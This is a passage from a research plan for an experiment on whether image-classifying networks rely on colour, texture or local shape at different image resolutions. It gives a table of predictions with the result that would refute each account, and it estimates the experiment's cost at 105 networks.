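The signal-strength account holds that networks use whichever features are large and consistent. It is hard to refute unless the experimenter measures the strength of each feature before training the main networks. One rough measure is how accurately a simple classifier can separate the classes using only average colour, only grey texture statistics or only outlines. The experimenter would record these accuracies for every class set and image size.

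The table gives the predictions. "Small tiles" are the tiles of the 8×8 grid, and their effect is the damage that shuffling causes beyond that from the false lines.

| Account | Greyscale | Average colour only | Grey texture only | Small tiles shuffled | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, on small images | Costs a lot at 32 | Well above 10% at 32 | Near 10% at 32 | Costs little at 32 | At 32, greyscale costs less than shuffling |
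| Texture, on large images | Costs little at 224 | Near 10% at 224 | Well above 10% at 224 | Costs little at 224 | At 224, grey texture gives about 10%, although a network trained on it does well |
| Local shape, at all sizes | Costs little | Near 10% | Near 10% | Costs more than any other change while parts are visible | At 224, shuffling costs hardly more than the false lines |
| Signal strength | Costs most for birds, at all sizes | Above 10% only where average colours differ between classes | Above 10% only where surfaces differ and the detail survives | Costs most where parts are the strongest feature | The order of the features doesn't follow the strengths measured beforehand |

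The first two rows are not enough to support the resolution claim, which requires reliance to shift from texture to colour between the 224-pixel pictures and the enlarged 32-pixel ones in all three class sets. If the shift appears only when the small pictures are not enlarged, the cause is the network's geometry. If it appears for birds but not for dogs, resolution matters only where colour can replace the lost texture. If the networks rely on coarse shape instead, greyscale will reduce accuracy only a little at 32 pixels, while the larger tiles of the 4×4 grid will reduce it a lot.

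The 32-pixel results for local shape will be the hardest to interpret. At that resolution a small tile is only 4 pixels wide, and an ear or a wheel rim may have disappeared before any shuffling. The comparison at 64 and 128 pixels is more informative about local shape, because fine texture has begun to fade while most parts are still recognisable.

With five random starts for each combination of the seven conditions and three class sets, the experiment needs 105 networks. Şirin and colleagues report that each of their networks took one to six hours to train on a single graphics processor, though most of them learned from more pictures than this experiment would use. At that rate, the experiment would take 105 to 630 processor hours.
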